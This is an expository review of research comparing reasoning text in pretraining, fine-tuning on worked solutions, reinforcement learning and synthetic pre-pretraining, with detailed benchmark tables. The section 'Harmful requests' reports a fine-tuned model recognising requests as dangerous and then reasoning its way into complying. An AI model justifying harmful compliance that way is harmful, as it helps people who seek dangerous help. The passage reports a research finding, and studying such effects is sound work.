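Developers usually save worked solutions for fine-tuning. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether including them from the start works better. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. The baseline trained only on a general corpus, which already contained some mathematics and code. Questions with reasoned answers made up 20% of the other three models' training text.

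One of these models trained on a large, varied collection that was 56% mathematics, 17% code and 27% science and general reasoning. Another trained on 1.2 million long solutions written by strong models, and the last on both collections. Before any fine-tuning, the large collection had the following effect:

| Test | Baseline | With the large collection |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (mean of two tests) | 47.2 | 75.6 |
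| MMLU (general and professional knowledge) | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 73.6 | 78.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.6 | 69.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 77.4 | 76.7 |

The gains were largest in the subjects that the added text covered. Common-sense scores fell slightly. The improvement on RACE is the best sign of transfer to other subjects, but RACE and the added text both consist of questions and answers. The added text also included general reasoning, so the mathematics may not have contributed to the improvement.

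The long solutions raised the average across all tests by 2.3 points, compared with 11.4 for the large collection. Akter and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, but repetition could account for part of the difference. At roughly 10,000 tokens per solution, the small collection has about 12 billion tokens, so 200 billion tokens of training would take about 17 passes through it. The large collection has 336 billion tokens, enough to train the model without repeating any text.

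Next, the researchers fine-tuned all four models on the long solutions to see whether the baseline could catch up. The baseline averaged 29.9, and doubling its fine-tuning raised this to 34.0. The weakest of the other models reached 37.3 with the normal amount, and the one pretrained on both collections reached 51.0. The researchers take this as proof that fine-tuning can't replace early exposure to reasoning. But doubling the fine-tuning added only about 50 billion tokens by the same estimate, while the other models had already trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning text.

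Some of the later scores also seem to reflect failures to give a readable answer. The baseline's MMLU score fell from 61.7 after pretraining to 52.1 after fine-tuning and 41.1 after reinforcement learning. On GPQA, two fine-tuned models scored 15.9% and 8.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Early exposure to worked solutions may have made the models better at finishing long answers without necessarily improving their reasoning. The pretraining scores are more reliable evidence, showing large gains in the subjects the text covered and small or mixed effects elsewhere.

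### Medical text

Medicine is a useful comparison because medical text contains many facts and relatively few worked calculations. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. Most of the medical models had continued pretraining on research articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. All 13 tests were medical, including licensing exams and questions about anatomy, genetics and nutrition, so they measured whether the text helped within medicine, not whether it helped in other domains.

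The researchers used separate questions to choose the best prompt for each model from up to 110 combinations of layout and solved examples. They counted a difference as a win or loss only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low.

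Jeong and colleagues also show that a less careful comparison can make medical training look successful. Without examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted every difference in accuracy, however small, the share rose to 70.5%.

Many of the losses seem to come from how the models wrote their answers. When the researchers forced the models to choose one of the permitted answer letters, the share of losses with three examples fell from 38.2% to 14.7%, while the share of wins stayed at about 11%. Medical training had evidently made some models worse at answering in the required form, but had not much changed their ability to choose the right answer.

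One possible reason is that the general models had already learned what the medical text could teach them. Jeong and colleagues point out that common pretraining collections often include PubMed articles, although the developers of several of the general models haven't disclosed their data. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The tests didn't cover open-ended questions or further fine-tuning, where medical pretraining might still help.

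## Fine-tuning on worked solutions, compared with reinforcement learning

The common view is that supervised fine-tuning on solutions improves a model only on problems like those in the text, while reinforcement learning also helps on other kinds of problems. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and others, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, gave this view its slogan. But according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, a 2026 paper by Ren and colleagues, Chu's group used synthetic tasks and did not train on long chains of thought.

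If fine-tuning fails to transfer, the cause may be the next-token objective, unsuitable solutions, or stopping training too early. Later experiments varied the text and the training schedule while keeping the objective the same.

### The same mathematics, trained two ways

Huan and colleagues found the pattern the slogan describes under more realistic conditions. Among over 20 open models tuned for reasoning, those tuned with RL kept more of their gains outside mathematics than those tuned with SFT. The models also differed in training data and starting points, so the researchers then ran a controlled comparison.

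The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions for SFT, and they kept only those with the right answer. One copy trained on long solutions that included Qwen3-32B's thinking, and another on short solutions written with thinking switched off. The third trained with RL.

On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, SFT on long solutions lowered the score while RL raised it, and on GPQA the two copies scored about the same. The gap was widest on tests that need little reasoning:

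| Test | Base model | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (questions about a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Unreadable answers may explain the lowest of these scores, but a model that can no longer answer in the required form has still lost an ability, and RL did not cause this loss.

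To find out why, the researchers measured how much training had changed the networks internally. They recorded each layer's activations on the test questions, reduced them to two dimensions, and calculated how far their average had moved from the base model's. On mathematics, the distance was 19.2 for SFT on long solutions and 8.5 for RL. On the tests that need little reasoning, the distances were almost equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, but the average scores were 21.1 for SFT and 53.2 for RL, so this measure can't explain the forgetting.

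The models' outputs are clearer evidence. *KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model's next-token probabilities was 0.283 for the copy trained on short solutions and 0.019 for the RL copy. In one example, the researchers asked for a resignation email. The base model would have ranked 158 tokens differently in the SFT copy's reply, and 14 in the RL copy's. The 158 included many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". A reply with long thinking has more tokens to count, but these words have no use in an email and evidently came from the mathematics solutions.

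### Who wrote the solutions

Unlike the SFT copies, the RL copy trained with rewards and on text it had generated. In the version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Huan and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own text, called on-policy training, matters more than using rewards. On-policy training transferred across domains whether the training signal came from rewards or from supervised learning.

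The mathematics of the two methods makes this plausible. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at Beth's cookie problem and six are right. On-policy SFT discards the two wrong attempts and applies ordinary next-token training to the other six. The simplest form of RL adjusts the parameters to increase the expected reward, using the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)\big]$$

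Here *x* is the problem, *y* an attempt, *r* its reward, and ∇ the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong attempts add nothing to the average, leaving only the next-token update on the correct attempts.

RL in current practice does a little more. The usual method, GRPO, weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six attempts out of eight are right, each right attempt gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training also makes the wrong attempts less probable. If only one is right, its weight rises to 2.65, so rare successes count for more. The model also writes new attempts as it improves, whereas an SFT dataset usually stays fixed.

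Training on another author's text can change a model more than training on the model's own attempts, because the model's attempts consist mostly of tokens to which it already assigns high probability, while the other text contains more low-probability tokens. For each token in the text, next-token training raises the network's score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.99 for a "Wait" with a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9.

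This explanation attributes the problem to the source of the text rather than the objective. It also implies a limit on what on-policy training can teach, because the model must write a correct solution itself before it can learn from one.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Ren and colleagues think some failures of SFT come from stopping training too soon. They also started from Qwen3-14B-Base and had Qwen3-32B write long solutions, keeping one correct solution for each of 20,480 mathematics problems. They trained the model for eight passes over these solutions, with 80 updates per pass, and tested it along the way. The table gives averages over three runs with different random seeds.

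| Updates | Passes | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Mean length of GPQA answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | ¼ | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 19,200 |
| 80 | 1 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 2 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 320 | 4 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 | 8 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

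The model's answers became very long before they improved. After 20 updates, GPQA answers averaged 23,300 tokens against a limit of 32,768, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer. Much of the dip therefore probably comes from unfinished answers rather than lost knowledge. At the early checkpoints, the model kept exploring approaches that didn't work. Later, it reached the right answer more often and in less text.

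When the researchers stopped training after one pass, instruction following had got worse, much as in Huan's experiment. With a learning rate one fifth as large, the IFEval score after one pass was 40.5, close to the 42.3 of Huan's model. But short training doesn't explain all of Huan's results, because HaluEval scores fell almost to zero in Huan's experiment, while in Ren's they rose after one pass at either learning rate. The two groups may have scored the answers differently, since they also got different HaluEval scores for the untrained model (54.7 and 35.7).

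Repeating a small set of solutions helped more than adding new ones. With 640 updates of 32 solutions each, a model that made eight passes over 2,500 solutions scored 59.9 on GPQA, while one that made a single pass over the full 20,480 scored 46.8. Kopiczko and colleagues had found the same with long solutions. Ren's group saw clear overfitting only when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made sixteen passes. Scores then fell on most tests, including mathematics.

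### What polished solutions leave out

The same group varied the training text but kept the base model and schedule fixed. One version kept the problems and final write-ups but removed the thinking that came before each write-up. Another paired the same problems with human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps.

The last version contained only Countdown problems, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target, and none of the usual mathematics problems. To make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, a solver might try 9 × 3 = 27, find that subtracting 5 gives 22, go back, and then find 3 × 5 + 9. The solutions contain a lot of trial and error, but no science or programming and little mathematical knowledge.

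| Training text for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same without the thinking | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, solutions by people | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long solutions | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The paper gives the base model's GPQA score as 44.1 in this comparison and 41.8 elsewhere. The test has 198 questions, so a 2.3-point difference means little.

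Removing the thinking cut the programming gain from 17.6 points to 2.8 and the science gain from 19.2 to 4.2. The problems and final write-ups were the same, so the mathematics in the write-ups can account for only a small part of the transfer. Two other results support this conclusion. Training on Countdown improved science and programming scores more than training on the mathematics write-ups did, and training on long solutions to programming problems raised the GPQA score to 62.5, almost the same as with mathematics.

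Published solutions usually leave out the author's search, and these results suggest that it is the part that transfers best.

However, the lack of search doesn't explain why training on NuminaMath lowered the programming score by 17 points, because the write-ups without thinking also omit the search and they raised the score slightly. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the uneven quality of NuminaMath's solutions. Many different people wrote those solutions, whereas another Qwen model wrote the write-ups, so NuminaMath's solutions may also be further from the way Qwen3-14B writes. Training on careful human solutions that include the false starts could separate these explanations.

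Training on long solutions also teaches a model to write longer answers at test time. In the 4-billion-parameter version of the experiment, GPQA answers averaged about 2,000 tokens when the training solutions left out the thinking and 18,800 when they included it. Some of the gain may come from the extra calculation that longer answers allow. But length alone isn't enough, since the answers from the checkpoint after 20 updates were the longest and among the worst.

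### Weaker models

The benefit depended heavily on the base model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained for the same eight passes on the long mathematics solutions, and its score fell from 58.9 to 56.2 on MATH500 and from 14.3 to 9.4 on GPQA, where random guessing would score 25. Its GPQA answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end of training. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens.

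Ren and colleagues compared this model with the 14-billion-parameter one on eleven long solutions from the training text, about 122,000 tokens. The larger model gave a higher probability to 89% of the tokens. Its advantage was greatest on words that mark a change of direction, such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small model had learned much of the local calculation but was worse at predicting when the writer would stop and reconsider. A model that reproduces this style at the wrong points can easily end up in a loop.

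The base model's mathematical ability matters as well as its size. InternLM2.5-20B-Base has more parameters than Qwen3-14B-Base but is weaker at mathematics. Fine-tuning InternLM on long mathematics solutions raised its MATH500 score from 53.7 to 80.3, while fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions raised the score only to 54.5. Training on Countdown teaches a way of searching, which helps only if the model is already good enough at mathematics to identify a promising step. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities gained in pretraining.

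Some of the apparent transfer in the smaller models probably comes from learning to finish and mark an answer, rather than from learning to reason better. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 14.6 on GPQA, well below what guessing would score. It scored 37.9 after eight passes over long mathematics solutions, 38.6 after eight passes over Countdown, and 38.2 after six passes over the write-ups without thinking. Such different texts are unlikely to have improved its reasoning about science by almost the same amount.

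Longer training can reverse forgetting in one model but leave much of it in another. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base improved from 7.8 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench after eight passes over the long mathematics solutions, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 42.3.

### Harmful requests

Training on long mathematics solutions also made Qwen3-14B-Base comply with harmful requests more often. GPT-4.1 judged its answers to 300 such requests, and the share that fully complied rose from 20.0% before training to 53.7% after. After training on the same solutions without the thinking, the share was only 23.3%.

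The mathematics contained nothing harmful, so the change probably came from the reasoning habits in the training examples. The trained model's reasoning often identified a request as dangerous, then justified answering anyway, for example because the information could be educational. A simple phrase detector found such reasoning in 67.3% of its replies, compared with 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its tendency to refuse as another one. If so, this is also far transfer, though of an unwanted kind.

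### Giving both methods the same number of solutions

Comparisons of SFT with RL usually give both methods the same problems but not the same amount of text. During RL a model may write eight attempts at each problem, while in SFT it sees one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the amount of text explains the difference in results.

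The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned new copies of the base model on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the model they had trained with RL. They began with one correct solution per problem and later increased the total to about 138,000, matching the number of attempts in RL. The larger sets contained 39,623 correct solutions and 98,641 with wrong answers.

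They measured transfer with twelve tests outside mathematics. The table shows the average scores, including an average without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, two tests of broad knowledge and reasoning. That average is calculated from the published results.

| Training | One solution per problem, all twelve tests | One solution per problem, without the MMLU-Pro tests | About 138,000 solutions, all twelve tests |
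|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.8 | 37.5 | |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 | |
| SFT, solutions from the RL model | 38.7 | 43.2 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL model, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 44.4 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 | 36.7 |

SFT did as well as RL when it used the same number of solutions and most of them came from the RL model. SFT on this mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but the difference is about the size of its standard error, so it doesn't show that SFT is better. Hou and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL averaged 42.5 and SFT on the best mixture averaged 42.6. They trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure the variation between runs.

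More solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B helped much less. This agrees with Huan's conclusion that a model learns best from text close to its own. The base model didn't write the RL model's solutions, so they were not strictly on-policy, but the RL model had started as a copy of the base model.

The training schedule may also have put Qwen3-14B's solutions at a disadvantage, because unfamiliar text may need more passes. Hou's group made a single pass at a low learning rate, the same combination that had produced no gain on GPQA or LiveCodeBench for Ren's model.

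The format of the answers also complicates the comparison. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1 on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10. The model must have left most answers unfinished or in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Without these two tests, RL's lead over this model shrinks from 9 points to 3, and its lead over SFT on the RL model's solutions from 5 to 1.6. SFT on one solution per problem, with 70% from the RL model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, averaged 44.5 on the remaining ten tests, almost the same as RL.

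Fine-tuning on more solutions may therefore have corrected the answer format more than it improved the reasoning. When the solutions came from the RL model, the larger set raised the average score from 38.7 to 43.7. Raising only the two MMLU-Pro scores to the RL model's level would account for 3.7 of those 5 points.

In the larger sets, 71% of the solutions were wrong. The researchers suggest that a wrong solution can still contain useful intermediate steps. A model can also learn from it how to lay out an argument and where to put the answer. This kind of learning is easier to explain as elicitation than as new mathematical knowledge.

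### Do rare methods carry the transfer?

Another reason more solutions help, according to Hou and colleagues, is that a larger set contains more rare methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods, from factoring to colouring arguments. A few methods accounted for most of the solutions. Larger sets contained more examples of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often on MMLU-Pro.

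The researchers then trained a model only on solutions that used common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods 455 times and got 40 of those answers right, while a model trained on the full range used them 550 times and got 108 right. The training text therefore seems to affect which methods a model tries. The first model used rare methods only 17% less often but got 63% fewer correct answers with them, so something else must have changed too, possibly the share of readable answers.

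They also prove a theorem about a small network with one attention layer. Each question has *K* correct answers, and each answer has its own cue in the text. The network starts with the correct link between each cue and its answer, so training only has to make it attend to the cues. RL rewards all the correct answers equally, and the network learns to use every cue. With SFT, the network learns to use a cue reliably if that cue's answer makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training solutions. If the share is at most 1/*K*, the network is right at most half the time on questions that contain only that cue.

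This is a possible mechanism, but the guarantee for SFT covers few methods. Shares can't add up to more than 1, so no more than log *K* methods can each have a share of 1/log *K*. With 1,000 methods and natural logarithms, the limit is six. The theorem doesn't settle what happens to methods with shares between the two thresholds, where most of the benefit of a larger set would have to arise.

### Uneven gains from reinforcement learning

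RL has uneven results too. It brought almost no improvement on the OMEGA problems that need an unfamiliar approach, and in Hou's experiment the average gain of ten points on the twelve tests came mostly from a few of them:

| Test | Base model | RL |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 9.2 | 45.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed multi-step tasks) | 10.9 | 42.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 23.3 | 50.1 |
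| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.7 | 30.3 |
| GroundCocoa (choosing flights that meet conditions) | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.1 | 76.1 |

Three tests account for four fifths of the total gain. The base model's scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard were so low that RL may mostly have made its answers readable.

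The lack of progress on the last three tests may also have a technical cause. Evaluation software usually scores them by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the model never writes out any reasoning. If Hou's group tested the models this way, neither method had much chance to raise the scores.

A comparison of SFT and RL depends on how well both models were trained, since training one badly can make the other look better. Ren and colleagues compared the two on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, for example by 63.3 to 51.2 on GPQA. But their RL model reached only 19.7 on AIME 2024, while Huan's RL model, which started from the same base model, reached 55.7. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match the total computation and that the result depends on the choice of rewards.

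### Teachers and base models

In these experiments, the solutions that transferred best came from models that had been trained with RL. Ren's group used Qwen3-32B and got similar results with DeepSeek-R1, while Hou's group got its best solutions from the model it had just trained with RL. Next-token training evidently can pass on a way of reasoning that helps in other subjects. But the experiments don't show that it would have taught the same habits from human solutions alone, and the one human collection they included did worst.

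The choice of base model raises a similar problem. Huan's controlled comparison, Hou's experiments and most of Ren's used Qwen base models, whose developer hasn't published the pretraining data. If that data already included long solutions with checking and backtracking, training on a few thousand more could bring out a habit the model had already learned. This would explain why training on a number game can improve answers about science.

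Ren's group did find gains with long solutions in models from other developers, including InternLM, Granite and Google's Gemma 3, but their pretraining text may also have contained long solutions. For a better test, researchers could pretrain two copies of a model with public data, such as Olmo 3, one on the full data and one without any text that shows checking or backtracking, then fine-tune both on the same long solutions. If only the copy trained on the full data improved in other subjects, fine-tuning would be eliciting a habit learned in pretraining. If both improved equally, next-token training on a few thousand solutions would have taught the habit.

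## Training on sequences with no subject matter

When training on the Countdown number game improves a model's answers about science, the model may have learned most of the skill earlier, in pretraining. Some researchers avoid this problem by starting with random parameters, so the network has no earlier abilities to draw on. They train it first on sequences of arbitrary symbols that a simple program generates, a stage they call *pre-pretraining*, and then on ordinary text. They compare it with a network trained only on the text.

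The sequences contain no facts, words or test problems. If a network trained on them first reasons better, leaked answers or useful knowledge can't be the reason. But any training changes the size of a network's parameters, and this alone can make later training more effective, so the experiments need to control for this effect.

### Grids with a hidden rule

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences generated by cellular automata. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change at the same time, each according to its own value and those of its neighbours. The paper's grid has 12 by 12 cells, each with one of ten possible values. The rule for updating the cells is a small neural network with random parameters, which calculates each cell's next value from the three-by-three block centred on it. Every sequence starts from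 a new random grid and uses a new random rule.

A smaller, invented example shows what the model has to predict. Five cells form a ring, and each line is one step:

```
2 7 1 8 3
5 9 8 9 1
6 4 7 7 0
```

Each new digit is the last digit of the sum of the cell and its left neighbour. The 9 in the second line, for example, is 7 + 2. Nobody could predict the first line, but anyone who works out the rule from the first two lines can predict the third. Memorising this rule doesn't help with the next sequence, which has a different one. A network can lower its loss across many sequences by learning to infer each rule from the text and apply it. It can also get part of the way by copying, because an arrangement of cells that has occurred before in the sequence will almost always give the same result.

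The researchers turned each grid into text by cutting it into 36 squares of two by two cells and assigning a token to each of the 10,000 possible squares. They discarded sequences that gzip could compress to half their size or less, because these were too predictable.

They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter network on 164 million of these tokens, then on billions of tokens of ordinary text. Compared with skipping the grids, this lowered perplexity by 4 to 6%, from 14.66 to 13.82 on web text, from 8.11 to 7.70 on mathematical text and from 1.92 to 1.84 on code. The largest reduction, on web text, corresponds to a drop in loss of 0.059 nats per token. Starting with the same amount of web text instead of grids did not improve perplexity on web text.

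The reasoning tests use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. The table gives percentages, averaged over four training runs.

| Test | Measure | No first stage | Grids first | Educational web text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | pass@1 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K | pass@32 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| BigBench-Lite (mixed reasoning tasks) | pass@1 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 12.7 |
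| BigBench-Lite | pass@4 | 25.9 | 36.5 | 33.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | pass@1 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| HumanEval | pass@32 | 13.9 | 13.8 | 12.8 |

The GSM8K gains are statistically significant but small. Training first on nested brackets gave 37.4% at pass@32, not significantly different from the result with grids. On BigBench-Lite, the grids raised pass@4 by 10.6 points and educational web text raised it by 7.6, but neither helped on a single attempt. The networks may have given more varied answers, which helps when a question has only a few options, although Lee and colleagues adjusted the scores for guessing. On HumanEval, the improvement over the network with no first stage was not significant. The result was better on MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks, where pass@32 rose from 17.0% to 21.5%.

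Before testing on GSM8K and BigBench-Lite, the researchers fine-tuned every network for ten passes over training problems from the same benchmark. The gains on these two tests may therefore mean that the grids helped the networks learn from those problems. The researchers did no fine-tuning before testing on HumanEval.

### A stack and a queue

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, used sequences that describe a *stack*. A stack works like a pile of plates: "push" puts an item on top, and "pop" removes the top item. The researchers compared it with a *queue*, where "pop" removes the oldest item instead. This is how both handle the same short sequence:

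| Operation | Stack, top item first | Queue, oldest item first |
|---|---|---|
| push 4 | 4 | 4 |
| push 7 | 7 4 | 4 7 |
| pop | 4 | 7 |
| push 2 | 2 4 | 7 2 |
| push 9 | 9 2 4 | 7 2 9 |

The network reads the operations and has to write the final contents, here 9 2 4 for the stack. Only these last tokens count toward the loss. Each sequence in the experiment had 128 input tokens, so the network had to keep track of many items.

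The researchers trained networks of 135 million and 360 million parameters on stack sequences, then on 2.7 billion and 7.2 billion tokens of educational web text, respectively. They then fine-tuned the networks on about 20,000 questions from each of three *multi-hop* benchmarks, where an answer depends on several facts. The networks received the relevant paragraphs and wrote short answers without any reasoning steps. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one. If the correct answer is "Warsaw", then "Warsaw, Poland" scores 67 out of 100 because it contains the correct word and one extra word.

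The smaller network gained 3.9 points on MuSiQue, the benchmark with the largest improvement. The gains were concentrated on questions with chained steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born, which requires finding the director before the birthplace. Scores did not improve consistently on questions that combine or compare separate facts, such as which of two films is older. The loss on web text was about the same with and without the stack sequences, and slightly worse with them in the larger network, so two networks can predict text about equally well and still differ in how well they learn to link facts.

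Shinnick and colleagues also used an artificial task with ten symbols linked in a ring. The network gets the links in random order and has to output the symbol that is a specified number of links, up to four, from a given one. Small networks trained first on stacks learned this almost perfectly, while those trained only on text still made mistakes on four-link questions at the end of fine-tuning.

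Training on the queue text first gave worse results on the multi-hop benchmarks than starting from random parameters, although the queue text used the same operations as the stack text. This is possibly because the queue allows a shortcut, in which a network counts the pops, skips that many pushes and copies the rest. In the example there is one pop, so it skips the 4 and copies 7 2 9. The shortcut doesn't work for the stack, where the remaining items depend on how pushes and pops alternate. Training on stack text with the final contents in random order kept much of the benefit, which suggests that keeping track of the remaining items matters more than listing them in order.

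### Before or after language

The stack sequences helped most when they came first. The table gives F1 scores for the 135-million-parameter network:

| Stack training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before language | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| After language, highest learning rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After language, lowest learning rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

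Stack training produced smaller gains when it came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through language training than when it came first. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that early training on stacks affects everything the network learns afterwards. They also fine-tuned copies saved at successive points in language training, and the copies that had started with stacks did better at every point.

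The comparison between early and late training is slightly uneven, because training can do more damage to a network that has already learned language. At the highest learning rate, stack training evidently damaged the network's existing abilities. At the lowest rate it did little harm, but the network may not have learned much about stacks either. Still, none of the rates tested produced a benefit. By contrast, a few hundred worked solutions can improve a model long after pretraining.

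### Where in the network the benefit sits

Besides its attention layers, a transformer has *MLP* layers, which process each token separately. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these layers carry the benefit. They trained tiny two-layer networks on simple tasks, then kept some layers and reset the others to random values before training on a new task.

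One new task was recall, in which the network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and has to give the value for one of them. After training on copying sequences, a network reached 18.8% on this task when it kept all its trained parameters and 99.0% when it kept only the attention layers. The attention layers had learned something useful for recall, but keeping the other parameters lowered the score. A network that combined the attention layers from training on removing duplicates with the MLP layers from training on a cellular automaton did well on recall, sorting and two kinds of addition, while each of the original networks did badly on at least one of these.

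Which layers carry the benefit depends on the training sequences and the later text. *Procedural Pretraining*, by largely the same team, reports that most of the benefit came from the MLP layers for natural language and from the attention layers for code without comments. Lee and colleagues, using the grids, found that attention layers mattered most for both web text and code, and that keeping the MLP layers hurt performance on web text.

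These studies also tested whether the benefit is only a generic head start. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that shuffling the parameter values within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of the benefit, except on sorting, where some of it remained. Shuffling the tokens in the training sequences also removed the benefit. Both the structure of the sequences and the precise arrangement of the parameters therefore mattered in these small networks.

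### A better starting point for learning

A network trained only on grids or stacks can't read a question. It has to learn language first, and for most of the reasoning tests it was also trained on examples of the task. The initial training therefore gives the network a better starting point for learning rather than a skill it can use immediately.

A good starting point for one task can be a bad one for another, as results for the tiny networks in *Procedural Pretraining* show. They give the accuracy after all the networks had trained on the new task, in percent:

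| First stage | Recall | Addition with reversed digits | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, four types | 98.3 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

Training on brackets makes a network look back for the matching symbol, an operation that recall also requires. But the same training more than halved its accuracy on reversed addition. Abstract sequences therefore seem to teach particular operations, which help when the later task needs them, rather than reasoning in general.

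### Larger models and stronger baselines

The benefit for prediction persists at 1.3 billion parameters. In *Procedural Pretraining*, a short first stage lowered the perplexity of a network this size from 28.8 to 27.3 on web text and from 3.45 to 3.36 on code. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense each rose by less than a point.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested larger networks, with up to 7 billion parameters, and trained some on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training first on interleaved brackets raised the average score on ten tests by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, and there was still a gain at 7 billion. Training first on ordinary text instead changed the average by at most 0.4 points. The gains came only from sequences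 that also made the networks better at retrieving words from much earlier in a text. Most configurations had a single training run, and the tests covered reading, science questions and common sense, not mathematics.

The most serious challenge comes from Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026). In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, they repeated the grid experiment and found a similar reduction in perplexity, 5.4%. They then changed the random starting values of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, by reducing their standard deviation from 1 to 0.02. Both networks improved, but the one not trained on grids improved more, which closed the gap. Lee and colleagues had tried two other ways of setting a network's starting parameters, and neither reproduced the benefit of the grids. But one involved only the attention layers, and the other copied simple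 statistics from a network trained on grids.

Stern and colleagues also question the control in which training starts with ordinary text. Earlier studies reset the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, between this control's first stage and the main training. Stern's group found that the reset raised the final loss, so the earlier comparisons may have put ordinary text at a disadvantage.

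When both networks received the same total computation, the one trained first on grids and brackets never reached a lower loss than the one trained only on ordinary text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text lowered the loss more than spending part of the computation on artificial sequences. The networks also lost their ability to predict those sequences once language training began. Mixing the sequences into the text throughout training preserved that ability but didn't significantly improve language prediction.

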